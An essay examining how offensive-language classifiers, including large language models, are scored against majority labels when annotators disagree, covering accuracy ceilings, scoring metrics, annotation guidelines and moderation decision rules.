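F1 scores for parts of a test set don't average exactly to the score for the whole, but a weighted average shows roughly how much the mix matters. The competition entries average 0.88 with the OffensEval mix and would average 0.81 with MD-Agreement's mix. BERT's average would rise from 0.75 to 0.82 if it were tested on the OffensEval mix.

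Leonardelli and colleagues concluded that the many unanimous tweets at OffensEval were most probably part of the reason for the high scores there. The weighted averages support this, but the mix of agreement levels explains only about half of the gap between 0.90 and 0.75. The competition entries also scored 0.05 to 0.08 higher than BERT at every agreement level. They may have been better programs, or the OffensEval tweets may have been easier at every level because all profanity counted as offensive.

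The organisers of the 2023 competition on learning from disagreement, Leonardelli and colleagues, found a similar decline across its four datasets. On the most divided items, where each label had between about 40% and 60% of the votes, the 14 best systems were wrong 46% of the time, which is little better than chance. Some of these errors were unavoidable. The votes on some items in the Brexit and chatbot datasets were tied, and the organisers had chosen the gold labels for those items at random, so no system could expect to get more than half of them right.

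### The highest possible score

Narrow majorities limit what a classifier can achieve because the label depends on which five people are on the panel, and the classifier doesn't have that information. Suppose a share p of the annotator pool would call a tweet offensive. The chance of a 3–2 vote for "offensive" is 10p³(1 − p)², and the chance of a 3–2 vote for "not offensive" is 10p²(1 − p)³, so the ratio of the first to the second is p to 1 − p. If 60% of the pool would call a tweet offensive and its panel splits 3–2, the majority is therefore "offensive" 60% of the time. Even a classifier given the exact percentage could do no better than answer "offensive" and be wrong in the other 40% of cases. By the same reasoning, that answer has a 77% chance of matching a 4–1 majority on this tweet and an 88% chance of matching a unanimous vote.

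A classifier given the true percentage of annotators who would call each tweet offensive would match an estimated 87% of the majority labels in MD-Agreement, and 66% for tweets with a 3–2 vote. These estimates come from a beta-binomial model of how opinions vary across the dataset's tweets.

Comparing the best results of 2023 with this limit requires knowing how the organisers calculated their scores. They describe their F1 as micro-averaged, which is the same as accuracy for a choice between two labels. But their baseline's score fits weighted F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores weighted by how common each label is. The baseline always predicts "not offensive", which is the majority label for 2,039 of the 3,057 test tweets, so its accuracy is 0.667, while its reported F1 is 0.534. Its F1 is 0.800 for "not offensive" and 0 for "offensive", which gives a weighted F1 of 0.667 × 0.800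 = 0.534.

The baseline also shows how the organisers calculated cross-entropy. It gives "offensive" a probability of zero, which would make the cross-entropy infinite, so the scoring program must have replaced the zero with a tiny number. Of the votes on the test tweets, 35.6% are "offensive", and using 0.000000001 gives 0.3564 × −ln(0.000000001) = 7.385, which matches the published score. The scores are therefore in natural logarithms, the same unit as the estimated limit of 0.44.

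| Program | Weighted F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not offensive", with certainty | 0.534 | 7.385 |
| 35.6% "offensive" for every tweet | 0.534 | 0.65 |
| Best result in 2023 | 0.847 | 0.472 |
| Knows every tweet's true percentage (estimate) | 0.87 | 0.44 |

The estimated limits are about the same for the test tweets as for the whole dataset. The best F1 and the best cross-entropy were already close to their limits, so even a much better classifier could gain only two or three points of F1 on this test.

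The limit depends on the version of F1. The program that knew every percentage would have a weighted F1 of 0.87, but an F1 of about 0.80 for the "offensive" label alone. A developer who reports 0.80 on the second measure may think there is a lot of room for improvement when there is almost none.

These limits are estimates from a smooth curve fitted to the vote counts, so they could be off by a point or two. They also assume that the classifier has no information about individual panel members. A classifier given the members' identities and labeling habits could exceed the limits. If one without this information scored well above 87%, a likely explanation would be that the test labels had leaked into its training data.

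Changing how a classifier is trained can't remove the limit. Muhumuza and colleagues trained classifiers for HateXplain on majority labels, on soft labels and with separate outputs for annotators. None of these methods restored accuracy on posts that divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", although one made the classifier appropriately less certain about those posts. They concluded that the gold label had never been reliable for them.

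### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can label tweets from written instructions, without training on labelled examples. In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such models on MD-Agreement. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a few labelled examples in its prompt, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on 5,400 tweets from the training data. The table shows how often these two models matched the majority label on the test tweets. The first and last rows are beta-binomial estimates.

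| | All tweets | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more annotator from the same pool | 76% | 89% | 73% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B, instructions only | 71% | 85% | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 80% | 93% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 84% | 96% | 86% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 84% | 96% | 86% | 64% |
| Knows every tweet's true percentage | 87% | 99% | 90% | 66% |

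On 3–2 tweets, nobody could be right much more than 66% of the time (last row), and the two best results are within three points of that. This limit seems to explain the low accuracy more simply than Lu and colleagues' view that language models lack the nuanced reasoning such cases need. The models had more room to improve on the 4–1 tweets.

GPT-4o matched the panel's majority more often than another annotator from the pool would. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports a similar result for offensiveness and other judgements: language models surpassed individual annotators in three of five datasets. A model can match the majority better than most people do without understanding the tweets any better, because a majority vote averages out each annotator's opinions and lapses.

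Without examples, the models tended to call disputed tweets offensive, including an average of 54% of those that annotators had judged inoffensive by 3–2. Lu and colleagues warn that a platform using these models could remove legitimate posts. The tendency seems to depend largely on where each model sets the threshold for offensiveness, since GPT-4o improved so much after seeing only four examples: one offensive and one inoffensive tweet with unanimous votes, and one of each with 3–2 votes.

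F1 can hide this tendency. On the 3–2 tweets in the whole dataset, OpenAI's older GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.65 and GPT-4o had 0.57, although GPT-4o was right more often (60% of the time versus 57%). These F1 scores are consistent with scoring the "offensive" label alone. By that measure, a program that called every 3–2 tweet offensive would score 0.62, higher than GPT-4o. The two models' scores imply that GPT-4 called about three-quarters of these tweets offensive and GPT-4o about half.

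In 2021, BERT had done best when trained on tweets with 5–0 and 4–1 votes. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on 3,600 tweets, it did best with 4–1 and 3–2 votes, reaching 82.5%, compared with 80.3% for 5–0 and 4–1 and 79.3% for 5–0 and 3–2. It reached 84.2% with all three levels of agreement, but that mix had 5,400 tweets, so the extra data may account for the gain. A language model like Llama 3 has probably learned to recognise blatant insults before fine-tuning, so more examples of them would help it less than they helped BERT.

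All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published scores by agreement level for 2026 models, but the estimated limit leaves them little to gain on this dataset. They may still have systematic biases. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tests 48 combinations of model and prompt, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for estimating what people think. Each estimate came with a confidence interval, a range that should nearly always contain the human figure. For offensiveness, the best combinations' intervals contained it 73% of the time, and the median combination's 9%. The intervals were narrow because the models labelled so many texts, but centred on the wrong value. If most of a classifier's mistakes go in the same direction, it can match most gold labels and still be badly wrong about the share of posts that people find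 offensive.

A good score on one set of gold labels also doesn't show that a classifier will make the same decisions as others with good scores. Weerasooriya and colleagues ran the nine classifiers from their study of political views on three million comments from the same news channels. They had trained eight of them on different public datasets, and the ninth was a ready-made program. Fleiss's kappa between the nine was 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the channel. Nearly half of the comments got no flags at all, which lowers kappa, but another 17.5% each got a flag from only one classifier. Whether a platform removed one of those comments would depend on which classifier it used.

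### Separate scores and vote shares

Developers could make scores more informative by reporting them for each agreement level, as Leonardelli and colleagues did. This requires no new annotation if the votes on the test tweets are still available, and it lets readers recalculate a score for a different mix of tweets. However, readers can easily misread a low score on 3–2 tweets unless the highest possible score appears next to it. The groups can also be small. With 113 tweets, as in the OffensEval sample, one system's score of 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.045.

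The groups are also imprecise, because a panel's split is partly due to chance. If exactly half of the pool would object to a tweet, a panel of five has a 31% chance of splitting 4–1 and a 6% chance of being unanimous. Some of the errors on "clear" tweets will therefore be on tweets that happened to draw a one-sided panel.

A second remedy is to drop the gold label and compare the classifier's probabilities with the vote shares. A classifier can do well on one test and badly on the other. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* reports that language models predict disagreement poorly, and that tests against majority labels can fail to show this. Training models to reason on problems with checkable answers generally improved their performance but worsened their predictions of disagreement.

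Cross-entropy has several flaws as a measure of how well a system predicts vote shares. It can't fall below the entropy of the votes, so it depends on how much the annotators disagreed. In the 2023 competition, the winning score was 0.185 on the chatbot conversations, where 86% of items had a unanimous vote, and 0.472 on MD-Agreement, where 42% did. The lower score doesn't show that the systems predicted the chatbot votes better. Subtracting the entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a prediction matches the votes exactly. The entropy of the MD-Agreement test votes is 0.337, so the winners' divergence there was 0.135. Even a program that knew every true percentage would have a divergence of about 0.10.

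Subtracting the entropy doesn't make the measure symmetric. If a program gives "offensive" a probability of 0.8 and all five annotators choose that label, the loss is 0.22. If it gives a probability of 1 and four of the five choose that label, the prediction is again off by 0.2, but the loss is infinite, or 4.1 with the organisers' substitute for zero. The substitute is arbitrary, and using a millionth instead of a billionth would have changed the baseline's score from 7.385 to 4.92. A few confident mistakes can decide a ranking. Being certain and wrong about one unanimous tweet in a hundred adds 0.21 to the score, more than the gap between first and twentieth place on MD-Agreement.

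The organisers cited research by Rizzi and colleagues on the odd properties of cross-entropy when they switched to the Manhattan distance in 2025. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) also uses the soft Brier score, which squares the differences between predicted and actual shares:

BS = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_c (ŷ_ic − q_ic)²

Here N is the number of tweets, ŷ_ic is the predicted share of votes for label c on tweet i, and q_ic is the actual share. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) points out that the Wasserstein distance, which the organisers used for rating scales, is equivalent to the Manhattan distance when there are only two labels, so it adds nothing for offensive tweets.

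The Manhattan distance is symmetric and easy to understand, and no single tweet can dominate it. But with small panels it rewards overconfidence. If 10% of the pool would call a tweet offensive, a panel of five has a 59% chance of including none of these people. A program that predicts 10% has an average distance of 0.24 from the panel's vote shares, while one that predicts 0% has an average distance of 0.20. The wrong prediction scores better, and would do so consistently over many such tweets.

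Cross-entropy and the Brier score don't have this problem, since predicting the true percentage gives the best average score on both. The Brier score is also symmetric and bounded, so it seems the best choice of the three for a dataset with five votes per tweet. It still can't reach zero, because five votes only approximate the opinion of the pool.

Lu and colleagues used the same squared error to test whether the language models' confidence matched the votes. They asked eleven of the models about each tweet five times, with varying amounts of randomness, and took the share of "offensive" answers as the prediction. This table compares some of the models' errors with those of two constant guesses, calculated from the published vote counts. The errors count only the "offensive" share, so they are half the corresponding Brier scores.

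| Prediction | All tweets | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.114 | 0.051 | 0.127 | 0.193 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.131 | 0.066 | 0.154 | 0.202 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.207 |
| 50% for every tweet | 0.135 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 34% for every tweet | 0.109 | – | – | – |

GPT-4o had the smallest error of the eleven models, but predicting 34%, the overall share of "offensive" votes, for every tweet would have produced a smaller one. The models usually gave the same answer all five times, so their predictions were mostly 0% or 100%. The predictions still partly matched the order of the tweets by offensiveness, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.70 with the vote shares. The results support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the models were overconfident, but the overconfidence may come less from the models than from the method, which turns a slight preference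 for one answer into near-certainty. A program given the true percentages would have an error of about 0.03.

Another weakness of these measures, shown in the 50% row, is that a constant guess can score almost perfectly on 3–2 tweets without distinguishing any tweet from another. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) warns about this problem and recommends reporting several measures for different questions. One is the rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the entropy of the votes, which shows whether the model can tell contested tweets from clear ones. A constant guess can't rank tweets. The choice of measures also matters for comparing systems, since the paper cites work in which model rankings changed with the metric.

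Developers who want to keep using precision and recall can use soft versions of both. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) notes that rounding soft labels to yes or no can make predictions look worse than they are, especially if most of the labels lie near the threshold. The soft versions avoid this rounding but tend to give higher values, so a soft F1 of 0.85 isn't comparable with an ordinary F1 of 0.85.

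### Scores for individual annotators

A classifier can predict the vote shares perfectly and still fail to identify which annotators disagreed. The error rate that Leonardelli and colleagues used for individual labels in the 2025 competition can reveal this failure, but it needs a suitable baseline.

On MD-Agreement, always predicting "not offensive" would get 34% of the votes wrong. By the beta-binomial estimate, a program that knew the true percentage of annotators who would call each tweet offensive, but nothing about the annotators themselves, would get about 21% wrong. An error rate between these figures could come entirely from understanding the tweets, so only a rate below 21% would be clear evidence that a program had learned something about individual annotators.

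An average error rate can also hide poor predictions for people with unusual views. Xu and Jurgens describe newer measures of whether predictions preserve the pattern of who agrees with whom. A program that predicted every annotator's vote from the tweet alone would fail this test even if its average error was low.

Some votes are unpredictable because people change their minds. Leonardelli and colleagues cite disagreement deconvolution, a method Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2021 to separate stable opinions from noise in crowd workers' votes. It estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves and uses this to estimate how a classifier would score against their stable opinions.

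The basic idea can be tried with the figures for MD-Agreement. A classifier that matched every majority label would have a perfect score against the gold labels but would still contradict 17% of the votes. Some of those votes would be lapses. When Abercrombie and colleagues repeated disputed MD-Agreement tweets after two weeks, 25.6% of the answers changed. If every vote has the same chance of departing from the annotator's usual answer, that chance must be about 15%, because 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. One can then estimate how many people hold a settled minority opinion:

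settled minority = (minority share of votes − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15)

If 40% of the pool would vote "not offensive" on a tweet, about 36% of the pool firmly holds that opinion, and a classifier that answers "offensive" contradicts all of them. If only 20% would vote that way, about 7% firmly hold the opinion, and most of the "not offensive" votes are noise.

This is a crude version of the correction. People surely waver more over borderline tweets than clear ones, so a single rate of 15% is too high for some tweets and too low for others. The rate also comes from 16 people. Applying the method properly to MD-Agreement would require repeated votes from its own annotators, which the dataset doesn't have.

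Khurana and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on models meant to reflect differing judgements, and most used only one or two types of measure. Accuracy, F1 and distances between distributions were the most common. None tested whether the models presented the differing views in a way users found helpful. Helpfulness would matter to a moderator, who has to decide what to do with a prediction that 40% of people would object to a tweet.

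### More votes per test tweet

All of these scores would be more precise if more people voted on each test tweet. With 25 votes instead of five, a classifier given the true percentages would match about 94% of the majority labels instead of 87%, which would make it easier to tell good classifiers from excellent ones. For a tweet that offends half of the pool, the standard deviation of the vote share would fall from 22 points to 10. The lowest achievable squared error over the dataset would fall from about 0.03 to 0.006. The limit for cross-entropy would stay at 0.44, because it depends on how divided the pool is, not on how many people vote.

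The drawback is that another 20 votes on each of the 3,057 test tweets would come to 61,140, more than the 53,765 votes in the whole dataset. Collecting extra votes only for the 856 test tweets that split 3–2 would take 17,120 votes and raise the limit on accuracy to about 92%. The training tweets could have five votes each, or fewer, since errors matter less there.

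## Whether an offensive tweet has one right label

More votes make a majority label more precise, but they don't show that the majority is right. If 53% of a very large panel called the tweet about German tourists offensive, the other 47% might have read it just as well. Several researchers have argued on such grounds against the single gold label. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Careful annotators disagree about many items.
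2. Most of this disagreement isn't error.
3. Where it isn't error, no single label is correct.
4. Scoring classifiers against a single label therefore misjudges them.

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) takes the most sweeping position, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", and calls the belief in one correct interpretation a myth. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) accepts gold labels for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) separates weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many opinions but may still merge them into one label, while strong perspectivists rule out a gold label and keep all the opinions through training and testing.

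### Disagreement, error and truth

There is good evidence that careful people disagree, and it isn't limited to crowd workers. When Aroyo and Welty asked medical experts how two terms in a sentence were related, the experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. A sceptic may doubt that crowd workers paid a few dollars an hour are careful, but low pay can also hide disagreement. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 346 papers in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that requesters partly manufacture consensus by refusing to pay for dissent, so workers give the answer they think the requester wants.

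Showing that the disagreement isn't error is harder. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences in which each label is plausible and treats slips of attention separately, but calls for more theoretical work on how to distinguish the two. Basile and colleagues also list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. When Abercrombie and colleagues showed annotators disputed MD-Agreement tweets a second time, a quarter of the answers changed, so many votes weren't settled opinions. Wavering over a borderline tweet doesn't seem to be a mistake, but it weakens the case for storing every vote as somebody's perspective.

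Even people who reject the idea of a single right label need some way to identify bad answers. Aroyo and Welty mark workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. By that test, a worker who is the only member of a small community on the platform could look like a spammer.

The third step, from "not error" to "no correct label", is the weakest. Basile and colleagues extend their case to medicine, citing a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. But a patient can have a particular disease even when pathologists agree poorly, because careful people can disagree about a fact that none of them can see clearly.

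A perspectivist can answer that there is no hidden fact about whether a tweet is offensive, so no later test could show that the two annotators who labelled the tweet about German tourists not offensive were wrong. This is a good answer if the question is about the annotators' own reactions, but one could ask other questions about the same tweet.

| Question | What makes an answer right | What a 3–2 vote suggests |
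|---|---|---|
| Does this tweet offend you? | the annotator's own reaction | some people mind and others don't |
| Would it offend most Americans? | the share of Americans who would mind | the share may be close to half |
| Does it break this rule? | the wording of the rule | someone misapplied the rule, or it has a gap |

The second question has one right answer for nearly every tweet, though five votes may not be enough to identify it. The third has one right answer wherever the rule is clear. Some tweets may have only one defensible label under all three questions. Khurana and colleagues want models to reflect differing judgements, but they make an exception for open calls to exclude a group from society.

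The conclusion about scores depends less than it seems to on whether each tweet has one right label. A score against majority labels shows how well a program predicts what most of the pool would say, even if no tweet has one right label. It should not be read as accuracy about offensiveness itself, because even if every tweet had one right label, a majority of five would often miss it.

### Opinions and rules

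A more serious objection is that annotators may disagree about a tweet only because their instructions were imprecise. If so, a more precise rule would give the tweet one right label.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to annotate. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators give their own opinions, as in a survey, and the dataset records how these vary. In *prescriptive* annotation, the dataset makers write one view into the guidelines, and annotators apply it even if they disagree. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive data, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive data.

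To show the difference, they randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
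| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed more than three-quarters of the disagreement. Judging from the figures, the more common label received about 80% of votes in the first two groups and 83% in the third, so chance agreement barely changed and the prevalence problem in reverse doesn't explain the drop. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one vote under the detailed guidelines is as repeatable as the average of about 14 votes on the personal question.

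The control group is the most relevant to MD-Agreement. Giving its members a formal question and a short definition did not improve agreement, and the tweets they disagreed on did not differ systematically from those that the descriptive group disagreed on. The control group's members probably fell back on their own views.

MD-Agreement's instructions mix the two kinds of annotation. The question is descriptive, but the definition and the request to set opinions aside are prescriptive. Leonardelli and colleagues gave annotators no worked examples and no rules for hard cases, so many of them probably used personal standards too. Röttger and colleagues describe datasets like this as "an undesirable middle ground without a clear downstream use". This criticism is a little harsh on a dataset built to study disagreement, but it is a fair warning to anyone who wants to use the labels to enforce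 a policy or measure public opinion.

The experiment shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently. It doesn't show that a tweet has one right label, because the guidelines had annotators judge whether a tweet met written criteria instead of whether it was hateful. Twenty people who agree on the first question may still disagree on the second, which the experiment didn't test.

Aroyo and Welty had already argued that detailed guidelines eliminate disagreement without improving the labels. One of their examples is a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital. One project's guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so everyone who followed them had to record that she was located in the capital, although the sentence implies that she had left.

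### Guidelines for the election tweets of 2020

Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, show in more detail how guidelines raise agreement. They collected tweets from the weeks around the 2020 US election. Two students labelled 100 tweets per round for three rounds, discussing their differences and adding to the guidelines after each round. A third student, who hadn't been involved, then labelled 100 tweets alongside one of the first two. The annotators marked whether each tweet was hateful or offensive, and what stance it took towards each candidate. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

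| Round | Annotators | Hateful or offensive | Stance on Trump | Stance on Biden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and second | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 2 | first and second | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | first and second | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 4 | second and third | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Both stance kappas were above 0.8 in the first round, so the students were evidently paying attention, but their agreement on offensiveness was no better than chance. If each student called about 12% of tweets offensive, as in the finished dataset, they disagreed on roughly 21 tweets in the first round, 12 in the second and six in the third. The last pair disagreed on about eight. The fall in kappa from 0.73 to 0.62 reflects a difference of about two tweets, which is too few to show that the guidelines worked less well for a newcomer.

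After the second round, Grimminger and Klinger added abbreviations to their guidelines, such as "POS" (piece of shit), which annotators had missed. This looks like the discovery of a right label, since an annotator who overlooks an insult would normally accept the correction. After the first round, they had stressed that name-calling counts as hateful and offensive. Their guidelines treat "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon" this way. An annotator who regards such nicknames as ordinary campaign mockery hasn't overlooked anything, so for that person the rule is imposed.

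One way to tell whether a standard was discovered or imposed is to check whether separate teams arrive at the same rule. The OffensEval and MD-Agreement teams roughly agree on name-calling, since MD-Agreement's definition also covers hurtful words that insult a particular person. They differ on profanity without a target, which only OffensEval counted as offensive. Even complete agreement within either team would not settle which rule is right.

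Such choices can affect what a study finds. Grimminger and Klinger report that 26.7% of the tweets against Biden were hateful or offensive, compared with 18.5% of those against Trump. But their search terms included nicknames such as "Sleepy Joe" and "Phony Kamala", with no equivalents for Trump, and they counted name-calling as offensive. They warn that the search terms may have biased the result. The second student labelled the final dataset alone, so its gold labels reflect one person's reading of the guidelines.

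### Agreement and validity

High agreement can even be a sign that a labelling rule no longer measures what it was meant to measure. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting annotators to agree and succeeded, but their results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

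In August 2026, Harvey and colleagues proposed treating annotation as a form of measurement, which would make this kind of failure easier to detect. A team defines its concept, designs a way to measure it, collects the labels, and then checks whether the measurement can be repeated (*reliability*) and whether it is correct (*validity*). Kappa is relevant only to reliability, and the television project was reliable but not valid.

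Validity has several parts, and teams can check some of them without knowing the true labels. Content validity means the labels cover the whole concept, so an offensiveness dataset that missed sarcasm would fall short. Discriminant validity means the labels don't track something else too closely. Menini and colleagues' labels had a problem with this, since the "abusive" label correlated strongly with profanity until annotators saw the thread.

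The proposal is better than asking whether kappa is high enough, but it doesn't settle whether a tweet has one right label. A team has to decide what "offensive" means before it can test whether its labels measure offensiveness. For subjective items, Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions or a better set of labels, which helps when the subjectivity is unwanted. But if the team wants to find out how opinions differ, these changes would remove the differences it set out to measure. Several of their interviewees believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but had to give each one a single label because the next stage of their work required it.

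### Racism and sexism are not matters of taste

In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) raise a different objection. They argue that offence is an individual experience, while sexism, racism and other "isms" depend on stereotypes that exist in a culture whether or not a given reader minds them. They list MD-Agreement among the datasets that blur this distinction by merging offensive language with hate speech.

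Offensiveness and stereotyping don't always occur together. The tweet "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" may offend a reader who dislikes swearing, but it contains no stereotype. The claim that women need to be protected is one of the paper's examples of a "benevolent" stereotype, and many readers would take no offence at it. By this reasoning, the tweet about German tourists relies on a national stereotype even if all five annotators found it funny.

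Cercas Curry and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about isms to differences in annotators' competence. They argue that people who have never been the target of a prejudice may not recognise it, and they doubt that any guidelines can make up for the missing experience. They recommend labelling offence and isms separately, using annotators with relevant experience, and letting annotators say when they lack the experience to judge an item.

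The paper is right that disagreement alone doesn't turn a question into a matter of taste. If an annotator has never heard of a racist code word, their vote reflects a gap in knowledge. It is harder to say who is competent to decide. In the Arabic dataset, the two women differed widely about which tweets were sexist, so belonging to the targeted group doesn't guarantee agreement. To pick the "right" members of a group, a requester already needs some idea of the right label. The paper concedes that isms such as racism and sexism are fuzzy at the edges, and that it may be impossible to write a complete set of categories or to find annotators who recognise every case. Its argument therefore supports a single label for clear stereotypes better than for the borderline tweets on which panels split.

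### Turning votes into a decision

A moderator has to either remove a post or leave it up, so moderation needs a rule for turning divided judgements into one action. Here are five rules applied to the tweet about German tourists.

| Rule | Decision | What the platform must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of five | remove | who votes |
| All five must object | keep | how much offence to tolerate |
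| A written policy | depends on whether it covers mockery of nationalities | the wording |
| Extra weight for the targeted group | unknown, as the dataset doesn't record nationality | which groups qualify |
| Human review of divided cases | up to the reviewer | what the reviewer should go by |

**Vote thresholds.** The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a share p of readers would find a post offensive, that showing it does harm h to each of them, and that removing it costs every other reader l. Removal does less harm if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × l, or:

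p > l / (h + l)

A simple majority rule gives equal weight to the harm of losing a post and the harm of being offended by one. If losing a post is three times as bad, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. By the beta-binomial estimate, only tweets with five "offensive" votes out of five would exceed that threshold.

Basile and colleagues describe a stricter method, the qualified majority, which needs at least 12 annotators and keeps a label only if the majority is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, that means a vote of at least 10–2. The same estimate suggests that about 55% of MD-Agreement tweets would pass. Panels of five are too small for this test because five coin tosses all match one time in 16, or about 6%, so even a unanimous vote isn't significant. A dataset maker can discard the tweets that fail, but a platform still has to decide how to handle them.

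Thresholds also depend on how many people object, not on how serious the objection is. They would remove a vulgar joke that mildly annoys 80% of readers but leave up a coded threat that only 20% recognise.

A written policy can treat a threat as more serious than a vulgar joke, however many people object to each. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. They recommend prescriptive data for training moderation programs, as does *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Readers can examine and challenge a written rule, which they can't do with the private standards of five anonymous workers. However, every policy has gaps that moderators must fill with their own judgement, and it may ignore the views of people its writers didn't consult.

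A tweet can also offend people without breaking a platform's policy. Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, labelled about 40,000 tweets on immigration for four kinds of incivility, such as profanity and insults, and two kinds of intolerance (discrimination and hostility). A platform could use these labels to remove discrimination but allow swearing. MD-Agreement's single "offensive" label doesn't make this distinction, so a program trained on it would flag tweets the crowd finds offensive even when the platform's policy permits them.

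An ordinary vote is a tie on the Brexit tweets that divided the Muslim immigrants from the control group. Giving the immigrants any extra weight, as the targeted group, would mean labelling those tweets hate speech. Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that when a minority with the relevant experience disagrees with a majority without it, the two views shouldn't count equally.

The rule works less well when the target is powerful or partisan. For the tweet about "#DISGUSTING #Democrats", it would give members of a party extra influence over whether criticism of their party stays up. Extra objections also don't always come from better understanding. Munir and colleagues cite a study of tweets from vulnerable groups in Chicago, in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. Munir and colleagues attribute the difference to a wish to protect the community.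 Familiarity with local slang would be a reason to trust the community's reading, but greater caution means a lower threshold for calling a post aggressive. That could lead a platform to remove more posts by the people it wants to protect.

**Human review.** To send divisive posts to a human reviewer, a platform needs a program that predicts which posts are divisive, because it can't poll five people about every post. Leonardelli and colleagues report that BERT did poorly when they trained it to tell ambiguous tweets from clear ones. Disagreement between their five classifiers wasn't a good guide either. By their published counts, reviewing the 8% of tweets in the original pool that divided the classifiers would catch only about a fifth of those that would split a human panel 3–2. Adding the tweets that all five classifiers called offensive would raise the workload to about 17% of the pool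 and still catch less than half. Newer programs may do better, but the platform should measure this before relying on review as a safeguard.

Reviewers also need something that the original voters lacked, such as the thread, a detailed policy or the chance to discuss the case. Bianchi and colleagues trained ten students until their alpha was at least 0.68 for two consecutive weeks, then had them discuss and resolve every disagreement under expert supervision. Some meetings ended with a label that no individual had given. That is a good reason to hold them, but it also means that nobody can reconstruct the final labels from the individual ones. A platform that handled appeals this way would have to record its reasons separately. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a simple way to do this, which is to have annotators report the guidelines they relied on for each label.
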